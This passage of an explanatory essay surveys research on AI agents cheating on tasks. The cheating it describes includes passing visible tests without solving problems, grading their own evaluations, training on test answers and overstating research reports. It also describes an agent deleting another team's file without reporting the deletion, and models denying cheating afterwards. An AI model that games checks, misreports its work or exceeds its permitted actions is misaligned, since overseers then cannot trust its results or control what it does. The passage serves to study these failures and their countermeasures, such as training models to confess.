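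*Incentive-Responsive Agents* also found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on models' success. Together, these results suggest that a penalty stated in a prompt has a much weaker effect than the formula predicts, unless the prompt also includes the calculation.

Seeing what happens to others may have more influence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments involving six leading models and 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem.

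When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In separate experiments, 34% still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Later, on a new problem with no submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

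Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. Two features of the baseline model may explain why. An agent whose cheat is rejected loses only the prize, so the penalty F is zero. If the cheat stays visible, it also shows other agents how to do it, which lowers their cost of faking, k. A developer who catches a cheat would therefore do better to remove it from the shared record than to leave it there labelled as failed.

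### When honest success is out of reach

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often AI models cheat when genuine effort cannot succeed. Its programming tasks come with tests that contradict the written instructions, so no honest program can pass. Cheating can therefore be measured by counting passes, without guessing at a model's intentions. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

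Tests in which honest success is possible give a different result. The UK AISI gave models hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of text while staying within set limits. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability.

The two findings are compatible. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so greater skill can only make faking more successful. If a better model can also solve the task honestly, greater skill makes both honest work and faking more successful, and the two effects may cancel out.

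Many real tasks are very hard but possible. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their findings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer two unpublished research questions. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

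These agents could produce everything that accompanies a research result, such as code, experiments and a written paper, much more easily than the result itself. In the baseline's terms, c was very high and k was probably low. An overstated write-up may also come from poor judgement rather than an attempt to deceive, in which case the cost of honest work would have little to do with it.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks. They told the models to reach a passing score and neither encouraged nor forbade cheating. Models cheated 30.5% of the time on the 20 open-ended tasks, which covered steps such as designing an experiment and reporting its results. They cheated 2.9% of the time on the 18 narrow tasks, such as writing fast code for a specific calculation.

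Every model cheated on at least three tasks. In one task, each model that took part designed its own evaluation and then graded itself. In another, models trained a text classifier on the answers to the test used to evaluate it.

The tenfold difference fits the prediction that agents fake more when honest success is harder, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A narrow task ends in a program that an evaluator can run, whereas a claim about an open-ended experiment may leave little evidence to check. Open-ended tasks also gave the models more control over their own evaluation, which made faking easier. The difficulty of honest success, the ease of faking and the detection rate all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

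Huang and colleagues could identify when cheating began in 51 runs. The median was 71% of the way through the run, as one would expect if models first tried to do the work and turned to faking when they fell short. In 27 of the 51 runs, however, the cheating followed a discovery, such as a file containing the answers. Agents that explore for longer find more such opportunities, so a late start may reflect easier faking as much as the difficulty of honest work.

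An experiment could separate these explanations by raising the passing score while keeping the task, the evidence and the opportunities to cheat the same. Any rise in cheating would then be due to the greater difficulty of passing honestly.

### The same tasks, different models

Cheating also varies greatly between models when the tasks and checks are the same. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by an AI security company in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

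| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test's definition of cheating covers more than falsification. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

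The scenarios offered every model the same opportunities, so the nearly eightyfold range must come from differences between the models. Some may be better at doing the tasks honestly. Training may have made others reluctant to cheat even where it would succeed, which corresponds to a higher k in the baseline economic model. Some may also have recognised that they were being tested. The tracker's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The differences among Google's models do show that the developer's name alone is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

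The UK AISI found a narrower range. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its hacking exercises, with 475 runs per model, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These differences could easily be chance. All three models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table, and the tests are different, so the two sets of figures don't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

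### Rewarding a confession

The Next Web reports that most of the models the UK AISI tested would not admit to cheating when asked about it afterwards. OpenAI has tried to train a model to admit it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a version of GPT-5 added a second report, or confession, after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could lower the reward for the answer.

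OpenAI's model keeps the reward for its answer and earns a further reward for an honest confession, so admitting a fake doesn't reduce its reward. This removes the obstacle that stops a factory from confessing once it has a permit it could lose.

For the same reason, developers shouldn't expect such confessions to reduce cheating. With the factory's numbers, a faker that confesses and keeps its permit gains 95, before any reward for confessing, while a factory that installs filters gains about 40. The developer does gain information, but if it used the confessions to penalise cheating, confessing would again lead to a penalty, and training might teach the model to stop confessing.

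On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of cases, for example, 44% of its misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed. The judge must also be able to recognise a false confession. Otherwise, a model can earn the full reward by claiming to have done nothing wrong, and the developer again has to pay for an audit to learn the truth.
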